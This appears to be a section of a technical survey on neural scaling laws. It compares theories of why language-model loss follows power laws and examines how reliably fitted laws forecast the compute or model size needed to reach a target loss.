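A theory of why the loss curve has its shape might show that the shape holds beyond the largest experiment, which a fit alone cannot do. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would make the reducible loss fall as a power law. They disagree about whether the exponents come from the data or from the network, and most take the irreducible loss as given.

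### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat prediction as the approximation of a smooth function. Suppose the function depends on d numbers, and a network with N parameters divides the space of inputs into N small cubes and uses a straight-line approximation on each. If the cubes have sides of length h, then N = h^−d. Within a cube, the approximation is off by an amount proportional to h². For small errors, the KL divergence behaves like the square of the error in the probabilities, so

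KL ∝ h⁴ = N^(−4/d)

The input to a real network has thousands of dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that the network keeps only the few that matter for the task. They estimated the number it keeps, the intrinsic dimension d, from the distances between neighbouring internal activations. When they trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/α was close to the measured d, as the theory predicts.

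The predicted and measured dimensions matched poorly for language. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but the measured dimension in a small GPT-2 model was at least 90. This is consistent with Sharma and Kaplan's theory, because they expected α to be at least 4/d, with higher values when the function has a simple structure and is easier to approximate. But requiring only that α be above 0.044 rules out very little. The 0.076 also came from a fit without a constant, and the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of about 11, which is even further from 90.

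The theory explains how a power law can last so long. With d = 53, halving h takes 2⁵³, or 9 × 10¹⁵, times as many parameters. Language models had followed the trend over five orders of magnitude in size, which reduces h by only 20%. Little is likely to change over so small a range, so the smooth trend is weak evidence about finer resolutions. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data might have extra dimensions in which they vary only slightly, like the thickness of a pancake. Only very large models would be able to resolve these dimensions, and beyond that size the loss would fall more slowly. Their measurements show some sign of such structure, since the activations from a single passage of 1,024 tokens had a dimension of only about 7.

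### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. One example is the skill of continuing a numbered sequence. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first. Suppose that the k-th quantum matters for a share p_k of all tokens, with p_k proportional to k^−(1+s). This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes the frequencies of words. If the average loss is b on tokens whose quantum the model has not learned and a on the rest, then after n quanta

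L = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + constant × n^−s

The following table works this out for s = 0.5, a = 1.8 nats and b = 3.8 nats.

| Quanta learned | Tokens that need an unlearned quantum | Loss (nats) | Reducible loss | Reducible loss if there are only 10,000 quanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 2.272 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.953 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.848 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
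| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.815 | 0.015 | 0 |

If the list of quanta is endless, every tenfold increase in the number learned divides the reducible loss by about 3.2, the square root of ten. If the list ends at 10,000, the first two rows barely change but the power law breaks down after them, so the breakdown would be hard to predict from small experiments.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the exponent for model size is s. If a model also needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, reaching a quantum ten times further down the list takes 10^(1+s) times as many tokens, or about 32 times as many in this example. The exponent for data is therefore smaller than the one for model size. It is s/(1+s), or one third in this example.

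The corrected Chinchilla fit does not satisfy this relation. Its model-size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

Michaud and colleagues tested the frequencies on Pythia, a family of public language models. The total loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies frequencies proportional to k^−1.08. They left out the largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, because it did not fit the trend. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar directions during training. The group sizes fell as k^−1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent. This is compatible with 1.08, but also with the 1.35 that the Chinchilla exponent would imply.

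*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) identifies as its riskiest assumption that the quanta are discrete. In an artificial task with 500 subtasks, networks learned each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) relaxes the assumption. It derives the power-law frequencies from percolation, the theory of how random links join points into clusters, and predicts that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

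### A data exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (February 2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predict the data exponent from two measured properties of a text. They propose that more training data lets a model use tokens from further back, because a connection between tokens n positions apart is only learnable once there is enough text to tell it from a coincidence.

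The argument has four steps:

- For every pair of vocabulary entries, they compare how often the second appears n positions after the first with how often it would by chance. The differences form a large matrix, whose largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. It falls as n^−κ. (They call this exponent β, which is the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula.)
- Estimates of these differences from D tokens have random errors proportional to 1/√D. The correlation stands out from the noise only if n^−κ is larger than a constant times 1/√D. The longest usable distance, the horizon, therefore grows as D^(1/(2κ)).
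- The conditional entropy Hₙ of a token given the n tokens before it falls towards the entropy rate H∞ as n^−γ. This resembles Hilberg's hypothesis, but allows a positive limit.
- A model that makes full use of the text within its horizon and none of the text beyond it has a loss equal to Hₙ at the horizon.

Putting these together gives

L − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

The last step assumes that models learn quickly within the horizon. If the excess loss there falls as D^−δ with δ smaller than γ/(2κ), δ becomes the exponent of the whole loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this for shallow networks and models based on counts of word sequences.

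They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Measuring κ only required counting pairs of tokens. Long contexts rarely repeat, so they estimated γ from trained transformers. The n-gram loss, which is the average loss on tokens with n tokens before them, is an upper bound on Hₙ. For small n, it stopped changing as the training set grew, and they fitted γ to the losses in this range. The range extended to 16 tokens for TinyStories, but the WikiText fit used only three points. Other architectures gave similar values.

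| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent κ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2κ) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted to the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

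The fitted values are given as 95% intervals. The agreement is impressive because the prediction was not fitted to the learning curves. But for TinyStories, the fitted exponent declines as larger datasets are included, and from the ninth point on, the interval excludes 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the law to fail once the horizon approaches the length of the context window. A positive entropy rate would also flatten the curve.

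Cagnetta and colleagues also checked the mechanism more directly. If it is right, the n-gram losses for different n should follow the same curve when the loss is multiplied by n^γ and D is divided by n^(2κ). The losses of the GPT-2-style models did so on both datasets. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with κ at about 0.65, outside the measured range. That value would predict a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's learning curve was compatible with 0.185. They do not explain this discrepancy.

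In the theory, the loss falls towards the entropy rate, but the experiments do not test this, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract a constant when they estimated γ and the slopes of the learning curves. If the loss equals Hₙ at the horizon, the slope of ln L against ln D is 1/(2κ) times the slope of ln Hₙ against ln n, whatever the entropy rate is. The agreement therefore supports the idea that more data lengthen the usable context, but it would look the same if the entropy rate were zero. The exponents 0.185 and 0.141 describe the loss with nothing subtracted, so they are not comparable with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.366, which describes the loss after subtracting a constant.

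The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. With κ = 0.88, a thousand times as much data would make it about fifty times longer, or more than a thousand tokens. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. Unless γ changed to compensate, the theory would predict a different data exponent for larger datasets. The theory makes no prediction about model size.

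### The larger of two terms

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) return to a Zipf-distributed list of patterns in *Effective Frontiers* and ask how far down the list each resource lets a model learn. They assume that the number of learnable patterns grows as N^g, with g at most 1 to allow for networks that use their parameters inefficiently. The exponents become gs for model size and s/(1+s) for data. The number of examples needed to learn a pattern does not affect the data exponent.

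The extra factor removes the conflict with the corrected Chinchilla exponents, which correspond to s = 0.58 and g = 0.60, but the theory does not predict the factor's value. Zou and colleagues tested the data exponent with small networks that had to reproduce whichever of 1,000 symbols they were shown. For five Zipf distributions, the predicted exponents ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 and the measured ones from 0.24 to 0.55. This is close, but the task was built to have independent patterns and no entropy, and they did not test the theory on text.

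Both *Effective Frontiers* and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by Subhabrata Majumdar, replace the Chinchilla formula's sum with a maximum:

L = E + max(A/N^α, B/D^β)

Model size and data each limit how far down the same list of patterns a model can learn. If there are enough data to learn the first 1,000 patterns and enough parameters to store the first 5,000, the model misses everything after the 1,000th, and more parameters would not help. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, adding parameters or data always reduces the loss.

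The table compares the corrected Chinchilla formula with a maximum law that has the same exponents. Both start from Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.157 nats, where the two terms of the maximum law are equal.

| | Sum (nats) | Maximum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Ten times the parameters and tokens | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Ten times the tokens only | 0.114 | 0.157 |
| Ten times the parameters only | 0.112 | 0.157 |

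The two laws are hard to tell apart using runs near the compute-optimal path, but runs far from it could easily distinguish them. At a fixed compute budget, the curve of loss against model size has a sharp corner at the best size if the law is a strict maximum, and a rounded minimum if it is a sum.

Majumdar's proof does not establish such a corner. When the two cutoffs are close together, it determines the loss only up to a constant factor. This is too coarse to distinguish the maximum from the sum, because the sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one. The proof is more precise when one resource is far scarcer than the other, but there the smaller term hardly matters and the two formulas nearly agree. The maximum is therefore better as a description of extreme cases than as a replacement for the sum.

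Majumdar's patterns are the modes of a matrix that describes how the tokens of a text depend on each other, averaged over many tasks. If their strengths fall as k^−ν, the ratio of the exponents is

α/β = ν/(d(ν + 1))

where d is at least 1 and depends on the architecture. The corrected Chinchilla ratio is 0.95, which Majumdar considers consistent with d ≈ 1 and a moderately large ν. But with d = 1, the formula requires ν to be about 19, which would make the second mode over 500,000 times weaker than the first. A ratio of 0.87, roughly one standard error lower, still requires a ν of about 7. His own rough estimate for transformers is d ≈ 2, which would keep the ratio below 0.5.

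The derivation also assumes that a network learns like a regression on a fixed set of features. Cagnetta and colleagues expect methods of this kind to have much worse exponents on language, because they learn too slowly from long contexts.

Zou and colleagues use the maximum to reconcile Kaplan and colleagues' recipe with Chinchilla's. In their account, Kaplan's recipe is optimal when data are unlimited and training steps are scarce, and Chinchilla's is optimal when data are scarce. Porian and colleagues removed the difference between the recipes only by correcting the compute count and the training setup, which suggests a more mundane explanation.

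### Exponents from the network

Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, argues that the power laws come mainly from the design of the network. In his account, the reducible loss has three parts:

- Models represent more features than their width m allows, so the features interfere with each other. This part of the loss falls as 1/m.
- Most layers do similar work and reduce errors by averaging, so a second part falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.
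- Training slows down when a softmax has to learn distributions in which a few tokens have nearly all the probability. This part falls as the cube root of training time.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, both are proportional to N^(1/3), which gives a model-size exponent of 1/3. In a single pass over the data, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the data exponent is also about 1/3. Both exponents are close to the Chinchilla values.

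Liu refitted about 200 of the recovered Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width, depth and data. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, against predictions of 1, 1 and 1/3. The average error was 0.4%, or about 0.008 nats at a loss of 2, which is as small as the precision of the recovered losses allows. However, he chose the runs with the lowest losses, and he justifies adding the three terms by analogy with earlier formulas.

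If Liu is right, the exponents should not depend on power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues' results support him, since models trained on random walks showed power-law scaling even though the data had no explicit power-law structure. The different slopes for TinyStories and WikiText may not count against him, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract a constant from the loss, and different entropies could produce different slopes. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on artificial sources with known entropies and different correlation exponents, then compare the slopes of the true divergence.

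### How far the theories support extrapolation

The theories differ in what they assume about the constant and in what must stay true at larger scales.

| Theory | Irreducible loss | What the power law needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Entropy of the data, if the network can approximate the true probabilities as closely as desired | The same intrinsic dimension at every resolution |
| Michaud and colleagues | Average loss on tokens whose quantum the model has learned, whether or not this is the entropy | Zipf frequencies far beyond the quanta learned so far |
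| Cagnetta and colleagues | Entropy rate | Steady decay of entropy and correlations, and a horizon well within the context window |
| Zou and colleagues | Entropy, by definition | An endless Zipf list and a constant g |
| Majumdar | Conditional entropy of the output given the input | Power laws in the strengths of the modes and in how much each contributes to prediction |
| Liu | At least the average entropy of the next token | More features than the width can hold, and layers that keep averaging |

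Majumdar proves that the loss converges to the conditional entropy, but only under assumptions that imply a large enough model eventually learns every mode. If a model in real training never learns some regularity, as with the checksums, the proof does not apply. Liu concludes that his three terms will not level off above zero at any finite scale. That may be true, but his L₀ can still include divergence.

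These theories show that a power law is a natural shape, and they make it less likely that the good fits are an accident. But none of them justifies extrapolating far beyond the tested range. Very different mechanisms lead to nearly the same curve, so a good fit doesn't show which one produces it, and the power law would fail under different conditions depending on the mechanism.

The account based on language statistics is the closest to being useful for forecasting, because researchers can measure correlations at distances that current experiments have not reached. If the correlations decay at a different rate there, the data exponent may change too. The forecasts would still be imprecise. With the predicted WikiText exponent of 0.141, cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.141), or about 12 million, times as much data. That multiple falls to about 1 million if the exponent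 is one standard error higher, and rises to about 400 million if it is one standard error lower.

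## How well a fit forecasts the model size for a target loss

Researchers can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a planned run from its model size and training data, or to estimate the model size and compute needed to reach a chosen loss. The 2020 forecasts for near-perfect image models and the 2023 forecasts of transformative AI both estimated compute from a target loss, which is much harder to do accurately. The loss curve is almost flat at large scales, so a small error in the loss causes a large error in the estimated compute.

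### From a loss to a compute budget

On the compute-optimal path, L = E + K C^−γ. Solving for compute gives

ln C = [ln K − ln(L − E)] / γ

Suppose the true E is higher than the fitted one by a small amount δ, or someone lowers the target loss by δ. Either change reduces L − E by δ and raises ln C by about

δ / (γ(L − E))

This shift grows without limit as the target approaches E. When predicting loss from compute instead, an error in ln C changes the predicted loss by only γ(L − E) times as much, and this factor shrinks to zero near E.

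The corrected Chinchilla constants of 2024 give E = 1.817 and γ = 0.178. If this E is 0.005 nats too low, the compute estimate is too low by a factor of 1.1 for a target of 2.10 nats per token, 1.4 for a target of 1.90, and 2.5 for a target of 1.85.

The formula for the best model size is the same with α in place of γ, because the size term A/N^α is a fixed share of the reducible loss along this path. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, express the steepness as the factor of increase needed to halve the reducible loss, which is 2 to the power of one over the exponent. With the 2024 constants, halving it takes 49 times as much compute and a model 7.3 times as large.

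### Two fits to the Chinchilla runs

The table solves the 2022 and 2024 fits for size and compute, using the unrounded constants of both.

| Target loss (nats per token) | Parameters, 2022 fit | Parameters, 2024 fit | FLOP, 2022 fit | FLOP, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 7 billion | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²² |
| 2.00 | 16 billion | 47 billion | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 1.90 | 52 billion | 457 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
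| 1.85 | 117 billion | 6.5 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.80 | 360 billion | no size is enough | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | no amount is enough |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the 2022 fit predicts a loss of 1.90 nats and the 2024 fit predicts 1.96, a difference of 3%. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differ by a factor of 21 for 1.90 nats and by a factor of more than 600 for 1.85 nats.

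The constants of a fit partly compensate for each other. Lowering E alone from its 2024 value to its 2022 value would cut the compute needed to reach 1.90 nats by a factor of about 170. The two fits actually differ by a factor of 21, because K and γ changed too. The error formula therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty when it uses only the standard error of E. Refitting the other constants for each value of E gives a fairer range.

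The data do not establish whether the loss of 1.80 in the table's last row is reachable. It is only 0.017 nats below the 2024 value of E, which has a standard error of 0.03. If E were one standard error lower and the other constants stayed the same, the target would be reachable with about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A forecast of model size from a target loss also needs a stated amount of training data, or a rule for choosing it, because different combinations of size and data can reach the same loss. For 1.90 nats, training compute is lowest with 457 billion parameters and 7.7 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a model of 150 billion parameters could reach that loss with 50 trillion tokens, at a little over twice the compute. With unlimited data, 67 billion parameters would be enough. A developer who expects to run the model many times after training may prefer a smaller one.

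### A forecast that came out right

Delphi, a set of open language models from the Marin project, provides one of the best tests of a forecast from compute to loss. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team predicted the final loss of its largest run, which had 25 billion parameters, 628 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP, from a fit to runs that used at most about a three-hundredth of that compute. The team registered the prediction in advance, so it could not have chosen the formula after seeing the result. The prediction was within 0.2% of the final loss.

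The team used the same architecture, data mixture and optimizer for all the runs, and set the learning rate for each size and training length by a fixed rule. This consistency makes it more likely that a single set of constants describes both the small and the large runs. However, the fitted runs varied in their ratio of tokens to parameters. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a run at the top of the fitted range that had about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest run.

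A fit that forecasts loss to within 0.2% can also give a good estimate of the compute needed to reach a target loss, provided the target is well above E. The 2024 Chinchilla constants give a loss of about 2.03 nats at 10²³ FLOP, of which 0.21 is reducible. If Delphi's curve is similar, a 0.2% error at that point is about 0.004 nats, which changes the estimated compute by only about 11%.

Long-range forecasts have also worked outside language. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a law fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Five later models used up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much, and their losses lay on the fitted curves.

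*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reported less success with a two-step method like the one Delphi's team used for benchmark scores. The method first predicts bits per byte from compute, then converts this to accuracy. The conversion fitted well, but the prediction of bits per byte became inaccurate once enough models were left out of the fit.

### Many formulas for the same runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the forecast loss can vary without worsening the fit. They took four published sets of training runs: 123 from the Chinchilla paper, 133 from Meta's Llama 3 models, 149 by Krajewski and colleagues, and Delphi's 81 smaller runs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each set by the standard method, starting the optimizer from 3,125 points. They then searched for other combinations of the five constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and kept the two that predicted the highest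 and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute in those runs.

The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between these two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. The search for extreme fits was local and used 20 starting points, so it could have missed some, and the true ranges are at least this wide.

Poor optimization accounts for part of this. The standard fit sets the threshold that the alternatives must meet, so more alternatives qualify when the standard fit is poor. The penalties of the standard fits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Starting from 32,768 points usually narrowed the range. But a finer grid of starting points does not always help, because it may not contain the points of a coarser one. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points led to a better fit than 3,125.

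To find out how far a fit is from the best possible one, Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of possible constants at once. They rewrote each power-law term as

A x^−α = c r^s

where c is the term's value at the smallest x in the data, r = e^−α, and s = ln(x/x_min). Since s is never negative for these runs, raising E, c or r can never lower a prediction. The lowest values in a region therefore give the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest values give the highest.

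For example, a region might have E between 1.7 and 1.8, c between 1.0 and 1.2, and r between 0.70 and 0.75. For a run with 100 times the smallest x, every prediction in the region lies between 1.89 and 2.12. If the measured loss is 2.20, all of these predictions are too low by at least 3.7%. Adding up the smallest possible error for each run gives a lower bound on the penalty anywhere in the region.

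The program discards a region if its bound is worse than the best fit found so far, and otherwise splits it in two. It stops when no remaining region could improve the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A similar search gives guaranteed limits on the predictions of all near-optimal fits. Each limit takes under a minute to compute for a formula with three constants. For the five-constant formula and the tolerances needed here, the search exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so they could not say how much of the 14- to 146-fold ranges would remain with perfect optimization.

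### An ambiguous example with a known answer

An artificial example shows that better optimization cannot always remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten losses spanning 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, with 2% noise, from a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then fitted a single power law plus a constant.

Two of the fits had penalties that differed by less than 0.12%, and the search guaranteed that both were within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The guaranteed range of predictions at that scale was 0.120 to 0.239 for all fits within 1% of the minimum.

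The formula that generated the data gives a loss of 0.045 at that scale, less than half the lowest prediction in that range. The true curve has no constant term, but a bend in a power law looks much like the start of a plateau, so the near-optimal fits level off too soon. Mlodozeniec and Frei built the example to be ambiguous, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with real models. But it shows that the range covers the uncertainty about the constants only if the fitted formula has the right form. Their method also does not account for random variation in the measured losses between training runs.

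### Why Delphi could succeed

Delphi's 81 smaller runs are one of the four ambiguous sets, yet Delphi's team predicted its largest run to within 0.2%. Both can be true because ambiguous data are consistent with many forecasts, some of which can be accurate. Either the team's forecast happened to be accurate, or its method was better at picking out an accurate one.

*Meta Models* (2026) gives evidence that the method mattered. It compares forecasts for seven larger Delphi runs, three each at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and one at 10²³. The team's forecasts were off by an average of 0.018 nats, while a Chinchilla formula fitted to the 81 smaller runs was off by 0.149. The comparison used an average loss over several kinds of text. If the losses were between 2 and 3 nats, a 0.2% error would be 0.004 to 0.006 nats, so the registered result was either more accurate than the team's average or concerned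 a different loss.

With the 2024 constants and a reducible loss of 0.21 nats, an error of 0.149 nats would correspond to a factor of about 20 in compute if the predicted loss was too low, and several hundred if it was too high. These factors are only illustrative, because Delphi has its own constants, but they are of the same order as the ranges Mlodozeniec and Frei found.

The units also make the two results look further apart than they are. On the 2024 curve at 300 times the largest Chinchilla experiment, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the loss by about 0.05 nats (3% of the total), and a 146-fold difference changes it by about 0.09 nats (4%). A loss forecast that is off by only 3% can still be useless for deciding how large a model to build.

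A more flexible formula does not necessarily forecast better. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and uses them to predict models of 2.8 to 12 billion. Increasing the number of constants from two to three to five reduced the error on the smaller models from 4.7% to 2.7% to 2.1%, but the error on the larger models fell with three constants and rose again with five. The five-constant formula can fit noise in the smaller models' results, and the resulting errors grow as it extrapolates further.

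*Meta Models* also corrected the Chinchilla formula with a machine-learning model trained on the formula's errors on the small runs. This cut the average error to 0.009 nats, half that of the team's forecast. The error was 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOP and 0.032 at 10²³, so even this method became less accurate further from the small runs. The method was tested after the large runs had been published, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance.

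### Errors at the ends of the range

Some measurements affect a forecast much more than others. *Small-Scale Experiments* works this out for the simplest case, in which E is known and the logarithm of the reducible loss is a straight line in u, the logarithm of scale. With n measurements and ordinary least squares, the forecast at u\* is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight of measurement j is

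h_j = 1/n + (u\* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

where ū is the average of the u values. For four equally spaced scales, the weights are as follows.

| Scale | Weight for a forecast one step beyond the data | Weight for a forecast three steps beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Largest | 1.0 | 1.6 |

If the reducible loss of the largest model is 1% too high, the forecast three steps beyond it is 1.6% too high. The same error in the smallest model's loss makes the forecast 1.1% too low, because it tilts the fitted line the other way.

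The measured losses of small models are likely to be too high, because poor tuning raises the loss and small models are harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings for a model of 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% for a model of 134 million. Poor tuning therefore tends to make the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic. With 4 random settings per model size, no scaling law was visible, and getting an accurate one took 256.

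If E is known, these errors stay manageable. Suppose the largest model has a reducible loss of 0.2 nats and its measured loss is 0.005 nats too high. The error is 2.5% of the reducible loss and grows to 4% three steps beyond the data. With γ = 0.178, the compute estimate for a target loss at that point is off by about 25%.

However, E is not known. The researchers fitted several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E and the long-range forecasts varied widely.

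Their comparison of two transformer designs shows how this can change a decision. One design puts normalization layers, which rescale the internal activations, before each main operation, and the other puts them after. The design with normalization first was better at every size tested. Which design was predicted to win at larger scales depended on E, a constant that the data barely determined. The fits predicted that the design with normalization after would eventually overtake the other if each had its own E, but never if they shared one.

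### Errors from fitted parabolas

The isoFLOP method introduces a separate error by fitting a symmetric parabola to an asymmetric curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that using a range of model sizes that is wide or not centred on the best size also biases the result.

To see how much this can matter, we can use the rounded 2022 exponents and fit a parabola through three model sizes, each four times the last. The parabola overestimates the best size by 2% if the true optimum is the smallest or middle size, and underestimates it by 9% if the true optimum is the largest.

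The error can also vary with the compute budget, which changes the exponent. Suppose the highest budget is a thousand times the lowest, and the tested sizes were too small at the lowest budgets and too large at the highest. The error would then go from −9% to +2%, and the exponent of the best size would be too high by about 0.017. Extrapolating to 300 times more compute would add 10% to the predicted size. Such biases are worth correcting, but they are small compared with the difference between the two Chinchilla fits, whose predicted sizes for a target of 1.90 nats differ by a factor of nine.

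### When the formula has the wrong shape

All these calculations assume that the formula is right. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, identify three situations in which the Chinchilla formula cannot be:

- With very little data or a very small model, it predicts an unlimited loss. A model that has learned nothing still has a loss of only ln V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, or 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens.
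- It predicts that a larger model is always better for a given amount of data. In practice, a model that is too large for its data can overfit.
- It does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, so it cannot describe training that goes over the same data several times.

They propose the formula

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^g/D^d

where L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T counts all training tokens, and D counts only the distinct ones. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. When h is small and the overfitting term is negligible, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

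For a fixed collection of text, the formula gives a best model size, beyond which larger models do worse even with unlimited training. The lowest achievable loss is therefore above E, and no model size can reach a target below it. How soon larger models start to do worse depends on the training recipe, as Kim and colleagues' results with strong weight decay showed. Bryant and Liu say that all their fitted constants depend on the recipe too.

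They tested several formulas by fitting them to the smaller runs in published datasets and predicting the loss of the largest tenth. The table gives the typical error, as a percentage of the loss, for four of the language datasets.

| Formula | Chinchilla runs | Runs with repeated data | Runs with up to 640 tokens per parameter | Farseer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
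| Farseer | 1.5 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Broken power law | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| Bryant and Liu | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Every formula had large errors on repeated data, including the one designed for it. The broken power law, which can change its slope, did badly even on the ordinary Chinchilla runs. In these tests it treated loss as a function of a single combined measure of scale, so it could not separate the effects of model size and data. Data from before a bend may also contain no sign of it, in which case no fitting method can predict the bend.

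Bryant and Liu's formula was the most accurate in 16 of 18 tests across nine datasets. One exception was their own set of small language models trained on TinyStories, where its error was 18%, compared with 8% for an earlier formula for repeated data. The tests covered much shorter extrapolations than Delphi's, because the held-out runs were those that used the most compute in each dataset.

The formula also shows that the best model size for a target depends on the price of data. In an example with partly invented constants, Bryant and Liu hold the total budget fixed and raise the price of data relative to compute. With free data, the best choice is a 5.2-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over 320 billion tokens. At a price typical of expert-written data, the best choice is a 0.21-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,250 passes over 0.86 billion tokens, and the loss rises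 from 2.14 to 2.66 nats.

### Making a usable forecast

A good fit to the small runs is weak evidence that a forecast is right, so the most useful check is to hold out some larger runs and predict them first. The gap between the fitted and held-out runs should be similar to the gap to the final target. Zhao and Ren also recommend repeating runs with different random seeds and checking the errors for trends, which can show that the slope or the constant is changing.

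The accuracy of a forecast depends on which models are used for the fit as much as on how many. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, based on more than 1,000 fitted laws, finds that predictions are usually best when they come from models close in size to the target. But results also vary between random seeds, so several small models can be more useful than one large one. According to MIT News, the paper's research group considers five models across a spread of sizes a good starting point. The group also suggests training the target model on about 30% of its data and extrapolating from there, which makes the extrapolation much shorter.

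The guide also recommends using losses from partway through training, but these are too high if the learning rate has not yet decayed. *Small-Scale Experiments* avoids this by training briefly from each saved checkpoint while decaying the learning rate, which cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%.

If the formula has separate terms for size and data, the runs should also vary in tokens per parameter. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N, and both terms become power laws in N. When the exponents α and β are nearly equal, as in the 2024 fit, almost any division of the reducible loss between the two terms fits equally well. The forecast may still be good for larger models with the same ratio, but it will be unreliable for other ratios.

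Forecasters should report a range, but the usual statistical intervals are often too narrow. In a simulation based on Pythia, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard 95% intervals covered every loss at the larger, held-out scales only 61% of the time. It proposes conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from the fit's errors on data not used to fit it. These intervals are reliable only to the extent that those errors resemble the errors at the target scale. Another way to get a range is to fix E at several plausible values, refit the other constants each time, discard the poor fits, and solve the remaining ones for compute.

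The target loss should be well above E. With the 2024 constants and an error of 0.03 nats in E alone, the compute estimate stays within a factor of ten only if the target is at least 0.09 nats above E, or about 1.91 nats per token. It stays within a factor of two only if the target is at least 0.26 nats above E, or about 2.08. Chinchilla's fitted loss of 1.974 is already below that second threshold.
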